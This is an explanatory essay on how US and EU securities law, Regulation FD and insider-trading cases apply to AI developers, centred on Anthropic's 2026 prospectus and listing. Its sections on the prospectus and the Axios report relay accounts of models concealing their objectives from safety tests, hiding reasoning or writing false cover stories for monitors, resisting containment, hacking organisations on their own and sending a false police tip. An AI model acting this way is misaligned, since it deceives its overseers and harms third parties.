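Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, almost five months after the SEC received a confidential draft. The filing ran to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In a comparison included in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the second-longest risk section had about 50,400 words.

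A long list of risks is weak evidence of a company's candour, and the individual sentences in it are more informative. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. They have good reason to, since a buyer who has read a warning will find it harder to claim that the company misled them.

Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. It described systems that might take harmful actions on their own and at scale, either because their goals were wrong or because they were trying to preserve themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes a warning that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps the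 whole industry, to cover.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The quoted sentence supports his point about grammar, since a reader can't tell whether the concerns came from a few junior employees or from the chief executive. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, before the prospectus appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word this risk, after an Anthropic researcher put it above 10%. The lawyers didn't have to give a number, because the SEC's rule on risk factors, Item 105, requires companies to discuss what makes the shares risky but not how likely each risk is.

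*Basic*'s formula gives strange results when the risk is human extinction. A 10% chance of losing all of a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $150 billion, more than three times the loss from the withheld model. But selling shares before extinction would leave a shareholder no better off than keeping them. The information is very important, but it is hard to say how it should affect a decision about Anthropic's shares.

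Anthropic was more concrete about capabilities and failures. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and that it expected the same of future models. It described its safeguards as incomplete and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes these passages. The words "have been" matter because of the Facebook case. Anthropic was telling buyers that people had already got round its safeguards, not only that they might.

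These sentences are still too general for a buyer to tell how much help a model gave or how often the safeguards failed. Some incidents were already public. Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked three organisations on their own during tests, and police in Philadelphia said that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder investigation in July, ABC News reported. Such reports are part of the total mix of information, so repeating them in a prospectus may add little for a buyer who follows the news.

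Anthropic told investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does a growing amount of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. Nolan also reports Anthropic's warning that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". For someone concerned about danger, this is one of the more useful sentences in the filing because it concerns the reliability of the tests on which Anthropic's other assurances depend.

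### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, five days after trading in Anthropic's shares began, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said some models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning completely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. People inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

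OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Much of this was already in the prospectus in some form. Anthropic had told investors that models could conceal their objectives and escape the company's control, and that some of its own people feared a catastrophe. Investors also had public evidence that the company had stronger models it had not released. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

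The biggest difference concerns sales. If many employees doubt that Anthropic can safely release its best models, investors have to consider whether the company will earn money from those models. This is close to the $45 billion example. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Under that plan, long delays could be very expensive. A company might earn something by selling the results of a model it keeps to itself, as some of Axios' sources suggested, but investors would have to value that business differently.

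Anthropic wrote that misaligned models inside the company "could" operate outside its intended controls, while the sources said that the most advanced models were already hard to control in tests. A lawyer for disappointed investors would compare this with the Facebook case and use *Omnicare* to argue that the company should have told buyers about its staff's doubts.

The report does not establish that Anthropic broke the law. Its sources are anonymous, it mostly describes the two companies together, and it doesn't date the internal debates. A court would need to know what Anthropic's managers knew when the registration statement took effect in November, and would look at the final text, including any amendments after 26 October. It would also have to decide whether staff disagreement over future releases was material before the company had made a decision. *Basic* suggests it could be, because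 merger talks counted as material before there was an agreement. But an employee's fear that a model is unsafe is less definite than a negotiation between two companies, and Anthropic had warned buyers at length about the same general danger.

OpenAI's employees reportedly had the same fears, but OpenAI was still private and had no public prospectus in which to mention them.

### Proposals to widen disclosure

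A year before Anthropic's listing, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the SEC treat AI much as it treats cybersecurity. Since 2023, the SEC has required companies to report a material cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Under the proposal, companies would also report material AI incidents on Form 8-K and include a standing section on AI in their annual reports. The SEC would first publish guidance on which incidents are material, with examples such as a systematic model failure, a major outage or an important change to safety guardrails.

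Strauss and colleagues searched for mentions of AI in the Form 8-K filings of 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Most of the 7,856 filings they found were about business deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. They used a language model to sort the filings by tone, and it classified about two-thirds as positive. Companies evidently use the form to announce good news about AI, though we can't tell from this sample how many incidents they should have reported.

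Strauss and colleagues also wanted to stop the largest developers from staying private. The 2012 JOBS Act raised the number of shareholders at which a company must start reporting publicly from 500 to 2,000, and a fund that pools money from many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such funds and cap how much a company can raise privately, perhaps at $1 billion. Anthropic now reports publicly because it chose to list, but a rule like this could require OpenAI to report even if it didn't want to list.

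On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on behalf of investors, made a more modest recommendation that companies disclose how they define "artificial intelligence", how their boards oversee its use and, where material, how it affects their operations and products. The committee found that only 40% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about AI and that 15% described board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, responded coolly, warning against detailed rules for "every 'new thing' that affects a business". The law firm thought the agency was unlikely to act.

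Langevoort discusses a narrower change that would apply to every listed company. The SEC could make executives certify that, to their knowledge, a report omits no material information the rules require. A knowing omission would then make the certification false, and investors could sue despite *Macquarie*.

None of these proposals would require a company to report a dangerous capability just because it exists. Strauss and colleagues say a filing should depend on how AI affects a company's operations, customers, compliance or finances, and they consider capability thresholds arbitrary. Under their rule, a listed developer whose agents attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would have to file only if the attack significantly affected the developer's own business. The model in the second example, which adds $100 million a year in expected harm, might never require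 a filing.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that stories about a runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings, and that the risks the public most needs to hear about come from competition for profit. Courts and boards already know how to apply materiality, which is an advantage over an untried test. A year after the paper, however, Anthropic included a runaway system in its own risk factors, so at least one developer's lawyers thought investors should read about it.

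Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the opposite complaint, that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. He calls for a second prospectus about those risks. Most of its readers would never own the shares, so the developer could not decide what to include by asking whether a reasonable investor would care. State transparency laws, covered in a later section, are already a step in this direction.

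## How Regulation FD treats telling some investors first

A developer that decides to tell investors about a dangerous capability must also decide whether to tell them all at once. In the 1990s, many listed US companies told a few people first. A finance chief would warn some analysts that the quarter's profits would disappoint, the analysts would call their best clients, and the clients would sell their shares to people who hadn't heard.

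Insider trading law did little to stop this. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an insider who passes on secret information breaks the law only if he gets a personal benefit from it. According to *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*, the SEC's explanation of its new rule, many lawyers took this to mean that an officer who briefed analysts for the company's sake was safe. The SEC had once settled with an executive after alleging that he tipped analysts to protect his reputation, but it was unlikely to be able to prove such a motive every time.

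On 10 August 2000 the SEC approved Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which applies regardless of anyone's motive. Its chair, Arthur Levitt, called good information "the lifeblood of strong, vibrant markets" in *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000). The agency also worried that managers who chose who got the news early could reward analysts who wrote favorably about the company and cut off those who didn't.

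### What the rule requires

Deloitte's *Regulation FD* reproduces the rule's core sentence. When a company, or someone acting on its behalf, gives inside information about the company to certain kinds of people, the company must also make that information public, "simultaneously" if the disclosure was intentional and "promptly" if it wasn't. Most of the detail is in the definitions, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation FD* (2018) sets out.

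The rule covers companies that must file regular reports with the SEC, including Microsoft, Alphabet, SpaceX and, since November 2026, Anthropic. It excludes most foreign companies, even those listed on a US exchange.

Regulation FD covers people who speak for the company, meaning its directors, executives, investor or press officers, and any other employee or agent who regularly talks to investors. An engineer who tells a friend at a hedge fund about a test result is breaching a duty to the company, so he falls under insider trading law rather than Regulation FD. But if an executive sends the engineer to the fund with the results, the rule still applies, because the executive is responsible for what the engineer discloses.

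Regulation FD covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and investment funds, including hedge funds, and to the people who work for them. It also covers disclosures to shareholders if the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on what they heard.

A disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. The company must release intentionally disclosed information to the public at the same time. If an executive discloses it unintentionally, the company must publish it as soon as it reasonably can after a senior official finds out, and no later than 24 hours or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the official finds out at five on a Friday afternoon, the company has until the market opens on Monday. It can publish by filing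 a Form 8-K or by any other method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release or a webcast that anyone can join.

The rule has two main exceptions. A company may tell people who owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and bankers, and anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The agreement need not include a promise not to trade, though someone who trades anyway risks a charge of insider trading. A listed developer can therefore give a favoured fund early news if the fund agrees to keep it confidential. Many funds would rather not know, because they could no longer trade the shares safely.

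### Governments, evaluators and reporters

The SEC first proposed a rule that covered disclosures to any outsider. Companies and news organisations objected that this would interfere with ordinary conversations, and the final version covers only market professionals and shareholders who are likely to trade. Under Regulation FD, a listed developer may therefore brief a minister, give METR its test results, tell a software company about a flaw, or give a newspaper an exclusive interview about a dangerous model.

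Some investors also manage money for a government or work with the company as partners. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, co-led Anthropic's funding round of February 2026. If Anthropic now warned GIC about a new model without a confidentiality agreement, it would have to tell the public too, but it could give Singapore's cybersecurity officials the same warning without doing so. Amazon and Google are large shareholders and also partners that test models under confidentiality terms, which also protect Anthropic under Regulation FD.

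Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of the board, is technically a shareholder. But its shares have no economic rights, according to the registration statement Anthropic filed in October, so nobody would expect it to trade on bad news about a model.

A developer that tells nobody about a dangerous capability complies with Regulation FD perfectly.

### The same fund and three developers

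Suppose a fund owns $2 billion of a developer's shares. The developer's finance chief tells the fund's manager that an unreleased model broke into nine of ten mock company networks, and that the developer will probably have to withhold it. The shares will fall 10% when everyone knows. By selling first, the fund would avoid a $200 million loss, and whoever bought its shares would bear it instead.

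If the developer is private, as OpenAI is, the finance chief may tell only this fund. The fund can't do much with the news quickly, because the shares don't trade on an exchange and the developer often has to approve a sale. The fund still could not tell another buyer that the model was ready for release.

A developer preparing an offering may also tell the fund. US law generally forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement. Section 5(d) of the Securities Act, which Congress added in 2012, lets smaller companies sound out large institutions before or after filing, and the SEC's Rule 163B extended this to companies of every size in 2019. Companies may hold these talks with institutions that generally have at least $100 million invested in securities, and with some smaller ones. Anthropic's revenue was far too high for section 5(d), so it would have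 needed Rule 163B for any such talks.

At this stage a company has to be more careful with the public than with the fund, because a public statement that raises interest in the shares may count as an illegal early offer. It can still publish ordinary news about its products. Anthropic's *Announcements* show that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began its roadshow, the formal round of meetings to sell the shares, the next day. But a developer with nervous lawyers may find it easier to discuss a worrying test result with a large fund than to publish it.

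The public learns some of what the fund was told once the prospectus appears. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, fifteen days before the roadshow, the minimum gap the SEC's staff ask for. But the filing might cover the hacking ability in one general sentence, while the fund heard that the model had succeeded nine times out of ten. Regulation FD exempts what executives say in the roadshow, but they are still liable for misleading buyers.

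If the developer is listed, its finance chief may tell the fund alone only if the fund's manager has first agreed to keep the news confidential. Otherwise the company must publish the news at the same time. The information is also most useful to the fund at this stage, because the fund can start selling within seconds.

### How large companies stay private

A company can come under Regulation FD without listing its shares on an exchange. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to register its shares and start reporting once it has 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are people or institutions that the SEC's rules treat as wealthy or expert enough to protect themselves. The company has 120 days to register after the end of the financial year in which it meets these conditions.

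Google and Facebook both ran up against the old limit of 500 shareholders and listed soon afterwards, in 2004 and 2012. AI developers have much more room, and the limit has never depended on a company's size. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* that Anthropic was worth $965 billion and still private when it filed its draft with the SEC. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count towards the limit, which matters for companies that pay thousands of engineers partly in shares. A fund counts as one shareholder, unless the company knows it is being used mainly to avoid the limit.

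### Two lawsuits and a Facebook post

Only the SEC can sue a company for breaking Regulation FD. It has brought few cases, and most companies settle.

Siebel Systems, a Californian software company, fought an SEC lawsuit that accused it of breaking Regulation FD. On 30 April 2003 its finance chief met a large investor privately and then went to a dinner for investors in New York. According to the SEC, he said that business activity was good and that the pipeline of possible deals was growing, a brighter picture than the chief executive had given in public that month. The shares rose about 8% the next day. In 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case. He found that the private remarks were the same in substance as the public ones, and criticised the SEC for examining the finance chief's words down to the tense of his verbs. He ruled that executives don't have to repeat the company's public statements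 word for word, and said that companies might tell the public less if the SEC punished vague remarks.

In early 2016, AT&T learned that it had sold fewer smartphones than expected and that its revenue would fall short of analysts' forecasts. In *SEC v. AT&T*, the SEC alleged that three investor relations executives called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures, so that the analysts would lower their forecasts and AT&T would not miss them. In 2022 a judge refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. AT&T then settled for $6.25 million, the largest penalty in a Regulation FD case up to then, and each executive paid $25,000. Neither AT&T nor the executives admitted wrongdoing.

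Test scores are more like the sales figures in the AT&T case than the optimistic remarks at dinner in the Siebel case. An executive who told one fund that a model broke into nine out of ten networks would have a weak defence, but one who said only that the safety team was "having an interesting month" would be hard to prosecute, even if the fund manager understood exactly what it meant.

In July 2012 Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page, which anyone could read, that customers had watched more than a billion hours in a month for the first time. He had over 200,000 followers, but Netflix issued no press release and filed no Form 8-K. The shares rose from about $70 to about $82 by the end of the next trading day. The SEC investigated but took no action. In April 2013 it published a report that allows companies to release such news on social media if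 they have told investors which accounts to watch. The SEC warned that an executive's personal page is unlikely to be enough without that notice.

### The essay of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic listed, Amodei announced on his personal website that the company had delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is mostly about legislation, but investors had several reasons to read it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

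The delay was probably material. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue that investors had no reason to care. The delay also surprised anyone who had read the prospectus as Mowshowitz did in October, when he concluded that, apart from bringing in outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

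The share price is weaker evidence. Nolan reports a rise of roughly 7% when the market opened, and Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, put it at about 8%, to $98.85. If the $1.5 trillion valuation corresponds to the $83 offering price, the rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. But the shares had dipped below $83 the week before and recovered to about $91 before the essay appeared, so a move of this size was not unusual. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. Investors may have been reacting to those rumours, or to Amodei's statement that no security incident had caused the delay.

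Whether Anthropic complied with Regulation FD depends mainly on who heard first. Its staff knew, but the rule covers only people outside the company. Anthropic had also told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model, for an article of 24 November about employees' fears. If that was the same delay, some of the news had already been public for six days, and giving it to a reporter broke no rule. Nothing public suggests that a fund or an analyst heard before then.

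The essay was well timed, since a first report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), was out by 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before regular trading began. A personal website is the kind of channel the SEC warned about in the Netflix report, so Anthropic would be safest if it had told investors beforehand to look there. Still, anyone could read the essay, and the national press covered it within the hour, while Hastings's post took longer to reach most of the market.

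Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions a Form 8-K, and both treat the essay as the source of the news. Anthropic may have filed one that reporters did not mention. If the essay reached the public broadly enough, Anthropic did not have to file, because no item on the form requires a company to report a training delay. A short filing would have taken almost no effort and removed the doubt about the website.

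The date of the decision may matter more than the website. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay, which moved pretraining from November to January. Anthropic set its share price on 18 November and raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If Anthropic had decided on the delay by then, buyers could ask why it left this out of the prospectus. That question concerns omissions and half-truths and has little to do with Regulation FD. Buyers have no such complaint if Anthropic decided afterwards.

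Now that the delay is public, Anthropic's executives have to be careful about private updates. Suppose a fund manager asks in late December whether training will still start in January, and the finance chief says yes. SEC staff allow a company to confirm an earlier forecast privately only if the confirmation adds nothing material, which depends partly on how much time has passed. The "yes" could be material here, because it would come four weeks into a six-week delay that Amodei had said he might extend.

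Regulation FD does not cover insiders' sales of their own shares, which fall under insider trading law. Anthropic's finance chief sold 830,000 shares on 27 November, the last trading day before the essay (Rao, 2026, *Form 4*). The shares sold for less than they fetched after the essay, and executives often arrange such sales months ahead.

### The European duty to publish

By contrast, Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company with shares on an EU market to publish, as soon as possible, any inside information that directly concerns it, even if it has told no one. The company may delay only if publishing at once is likely to harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the delay does not mislead the public. An amendment that took effect in June 2026 made the last condition more concrete by requiring that the withheld information not contradict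 the company's last announcement on the same subject. The amendment also removed the duty to publish the intermediate steps in a long process, so companies can generally wait for the final decision.

Anthropic listed in New York, so this law doesn't require it to publish. A developer listed in Paris that decided to postpone its next model would have to announce the decision promptly or be ready to justify its silence to the regulator. It could probably defend a short delay while it finished its tests. It would have more trouble defending a decision to keep a hacking ability quiet until other companies had fixed their software, because the regulation refers to the company's own legitimate interests. It would have to argue that causing a wave of break-ins would damage its own business too.

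Rumours also matter more in Europe. A company that is delaying publication must publish immediately if a rumour is accurate enough to show that the secret has leaked. A false rumour does not create this duty. If the story about encryption had been true and Anthropic had been listed in Paris, the company might have had to confirm the story that weekend, before anyone had time to replace the encryption.

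The contrast is smaller than it appears from the statutes, because Nasdaq's listing rules also require companies to disclose material information promptly. But the exchange lets companies wait if disclosure would interfere with their plans and they can keep the information confidential. It enforces the rule with warnings, trading halts and, in theory, delisting, but investors generally can't sue over violations.

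### Did companies say less?

When the SEC proposed Regulation FD, brokers and some companies predicted that executives would stop talking to analysts and that investors would know less. One of the SEC's four commissioners, Laura Unger, voted against the rule. Others have objected on free speech grounds, but in 2022 a judge rejected AT&T's argument that the rule violated the First Amendment. A company can still say whatever it likes about its models to everyone at once, though lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

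Early evidence supported the SEC more than its critics. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that analysts' forecast errors did not increase and that companies published more forecasts of their own. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that analysts' reports moved share prices 28% less than before, as would be expected if analysts had lost some of their private information. The rule took effect as the dot-com boom was collapsing and shortly before US exchanges changed how they quoted prices, so before-and-after comparisons can't cleanly isolate its effect.

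Regulation FD seems to have hurt small companies. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that analysts shifted their attention away from them and that raising money became more expensive for them. The effect was stronger for companies with complex information to communicate. Analysts will not ignore Anthropic, but its information is complex. An analyst who wants to understand what a hacking test measured would learn more from an hour with the engineers than from a press release, but the company's lawyers now have a reason to refuse such a meeting.

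Private meetings between executives and investors have continued despite the rule. For *What Are We Meeting For?*, Solomon and Soltes (2015) obtained one listed company's records of its executives' one-on-one meetings with investors. Hedge funds that met with the executives made better-timed trades in the company's shares afterwards. The executives may have broken the rule, or the funds may have been good at combining small, lawful hints. All these studies are about ordinary business news, mostly earnings, and none tests whether Regulation FD makes companies more or less willing to talk about dangers to other people.

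## Trading on knowledge of an unreleased model

Insider trading law may stop an engineer who has watched an unreleased model break into a practice network from trading shares on that knowledge. Regulation FD doesn't, because it governs what a company tells investors. Congress has never defined the offence of insider trading. Courts built most of the law case by case from Rule 10b-5, so lawyers have to apply cases about a mine and a bankrupt insurance group to AI models.

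### Disclose or abstain

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and brought up a core unusually rich in copper and zinc. Its president told the drilling team to tell no one, not even the company's other officers and directors, because the company wanted to buy the surrounding land before the owners learned what was under it. Over the next five months several people who knew about the core bought shares and options. The shares traded at about $18 when the drilling began and at $58 a month after the company announced the find.

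In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that the company had a good reason for secrecy, but held that anyone who knew about the drill core had to either tell the investing public or stay out of the market. Employees could not tell the public without betraying the company, so they could not trade. The defendants argued that one drill hole can't prove there is a mine. The court answered that their own purchases showed how important they thought the find was. One director placed his order minutes after reporters heard the announcement. The court ruled that this was still too early because the news had not reached ordinary investors.

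An early test result is a lot like that core. It is a small sample, the developer may have good reasons to hide it, and only a few people know about it. An Anthropic engineer who learns of an important result now has to keep it confidential and not trade the company's shares until the public knows.

The duty does not extend to everyone with inside information. Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that prepared takeover documents. The documents left out the names of the target companies, but he figured them out, bought the targets' shares and made about $30,000. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares.

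A stranger who found Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos among its unprotected files, and bet against security companies before *Fortune* published its story, might not have committed insider trading under *Chiarella*, because he owed Anthropic no duty. That could change if he had lied to get access, since an appeals court held in 2009 that a hacker who pretends to be someone else commits a deception.

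### The analyst who told his clients

On 6 March 1973 Raymond Dirks, an analyst of insurance shares at a New York brokerage, heard from Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding of America. Secrist said that fraud had vastly inflated the assets of the company, which sold life insurance and mutual funds. Regulators had done little about similar warnings. Dirks's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that a former SEC attorney had reported the problem to the SEC a year and a half earlier, and that the agency had closed the matter after a quick investigation.

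Secrist wanted Dirks to check the story and make it public. Dirks went to Los Angeles and interviewed the company's staff. Senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees confirmed it. Dirks urged William Blundell, the *Wall Street Journal*'s Los Angeles bureau chief, to write about it. Blundell did not believe that such a large fraud could go undetected, and he feared a libel suit.

Dirks also talked openly to clients and other investors. Neither he nor his firm owned any Equity Funding shares, but five investment advisers who heard from him sold more than $16 million of the company's securities, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). The share price fell from $26 to less than $15 over two weeks. The New York Stock Exchange then halted trading, California's insurance regulators seized the company's records and found the fraud, and the *Journal* ran its story.

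The SEC charged Dirks with helping his clients break the law. In its view, people who receive information they know is confidential and comes from an insider must publish it or refrain from trading, "regardless of their motivation or occupation" (quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court). The agency only censured Dirks because he had played an important part in exposing the fraud.

The Court cleared Dirks by six votes to three. It held that someone who receives a tip inherits the insider's duty only if the insider broke that duty by tipping. Secrist had not broken it, because he wanted neither money nor a favour and so gained no personal benefit. The three dissenters thought his good motives were irrelevant, because the people who bought shares from Dirks's clients lost money either way.

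*Dirks* applies whether or not there was a fraud. Suppose a safety researcher believes that a listed developer is hiding a dangerous model. She tells an analyst, who tells three funds, and they sell before any official hears of it. If she only wanted to warn people, then under *Dirks* neither she nor the funds appear to have broken insider trading law. Regulation FD wouldn't apply, because she was not speaking for the company. She could still lose her job for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

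In Dirks's case, the selling forced the exchange and the regulators to investigate, which earlier warnings had failed to do. The selling worked because the danger was that the shares were worthless. Selling shares in an AI developer doesn't fix any hospital's software, though a sudden fall in price may lead officials to ask why.

### Betraying the source, and giving tips away

James O'Hagan was a partner at a Minneapolis law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, planned to bid for the food company Pillsbury. O'Hagan bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, so under *Chiarella* he might have gone free. But in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that he had defrauded his own firm and its client by secretly using their information for himself. Under this reasoning, known as the misappropriation theory,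 a person who tells the source that he plans to trade isn't deceiving it, though he may be breaking a contract.

In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Court unanimously held that the personal benefit in *Dirks* need not be money, and that a gift of inside information to a relative or friend who trades on it is enough. An investment banker had passed secrets about deals to his brother, who shared them with Bassam Salman, a relative by marriage. A researcher at an AI company who tells her brother about a test result so that he can buy shares is tipping, even if she receives no money.

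### Private companies and other companies' shares

Rule 10b-5 covers any security, including shares not listed on an exchange. Stiefel Laboratories, a family-owned maker of skin treatments, bought shares back from its employees between 2006 and 2009. In *SEC v. Stiefel Laboratories*, filed in 2011, the SEC alleged that the company hid much higher offers from outside investors, and later its talks to sell itself to GlaxoSmithKline. The agency said the sellers lost more than $110 million. OpenAI would face the same problem if it bought shares from departing staff without telling them that its next model was far better than they knew.

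A private developer can limit trading in its shares by refusing to recognise sales. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that transfers through eight named firms were void, and later cut the list to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally*. The warning lowered the prices of publicly traded funds that advertised exposure to Anthropic. Someone who knew about it in advance could have bet against those funds without trading Anthropic shares.

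Lawyers call it shadow trading when someone uses one company's inside information to trade another company's shares. It matters more than usual in AI because a new model can affect other companies' share prices more than its developer's, as the fall in security companies' shares after the Mythos leak suggests.

The leading case is *SEC v. Panuwat*. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes he bought options on another drug company, Incyte, whose shares rose when the deal became public. In April 2024 a jury in California found him liable. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, the judge reasoned that news about Medivation was material to Incyte because the two companies belonged to the same niche of the industry. Law360's *Securities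 and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* records a fine of $321,000, three times his profit.

The Ninth Circuit heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Much of the argument was about the word "including" in Medivation's policy. The policy barred employees from using the company's secrets to trade the shares of "another publicly traded company", "including" significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says that the list is complete and that Incyte was none of these. The trial judge had read it as a list of examples.

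One of the three appeal judges, Lawrence VanDyke, thought the policy clearly favoured Panuwat and called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy". Another, Jacqueline Nguyen, was more sceptical of the defence. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) concludes that even VanDyke's comments suggest a new trial at most. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, and California's federal trial courts will have to follow its ruling.

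### An evaluator bets against security companies

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model for two weeks and sees it do the work of an expensive security product. He sells CrowdStrike shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

The evaluator's trade is probably illegal. He got the results from the developer in confidence and secretly used them for himself, as O'Hagan did with his firm's secrets. O'Hagan also traded in a company other than his firm's client, though a takeover linked the two. An AI model's link to CrowdStrike is looser, so a win for Panuwat would help the evaluator's defense.

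The case could depend on his contract. If it bars him only from trading the developer's shares, he can argue that it permits everything else. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no equity in the company, but that alone wouldn't prevent this trade. A developer would do better to forbid using its test results to trade in any company.

If the evaluator had instead bought ordinary access to a released model and discovered the ability himself, he could bet against CrowdStrike and then publish his results, because he would have no duty to anyone to keep the ability secret.

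### A bank trades on a software flaw

A bank that is a partner in a restricted release like Project Glasswing could learn through it of a serious flaw in a listed company's software, and one of the bank's traders could sell that company's shares before the flaw is fixed.

The bank would first argue that the information wasn't material, since one flaw seldom moves the shares of a large software maker. But information about flaws is sometimes material. In August 2016 the security company MedSec told Muddy Waters, an investment firm, about flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices before it told the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude and published the claims, and the shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude sued for defamation, but regulators brought no insider trading case. MedSec had studied devices it could obtain itself, and it owed St. Jude no secrecy.

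The bank's position is worse. If the software maker or another partner told the bank about the flaw in confidence, the trade is illegal under *O'Hagan*, provided the flaw is material. If the bank's own engineers used the model to find the flaw, the trade breaks the developer's condition that partners use the model only for cybersecurity, but the SEC would also have to prove deception.

A promise to keep information secret may not legally bar someone from trading on it. The investor Mark Cuban sold shares after agreeing to keep some bad news confidential, and the SEC sued him. In 2009 a judge dismissed the case because Cuban had not also agreed not to trade. An appeals court revived the case without settling whether that second promise was necessary, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A careful developer would put both promises in the contract.

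Large banks already separate the people who receive secrets from the people who trade. Under SEC rules, the bank is not liable if the trader knew nothing of the flaw and the bank had reasonable procedures to keep that information from him. That would be the best defence here, but it would fail if an engineer had told the trader about the flaw.

### An official trades after a briefing

For a long time it was unclear whether insider trading law covered members of Congress, who don't work for the companies whose shares they trade. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, members, their staff and executive officials owe the government and the public a duty of trust. An official therefore breaks the law by selling shares in the makers of common security products after hearing in a private briefing that a new model can defeat those products, if the news is material and not yet public.

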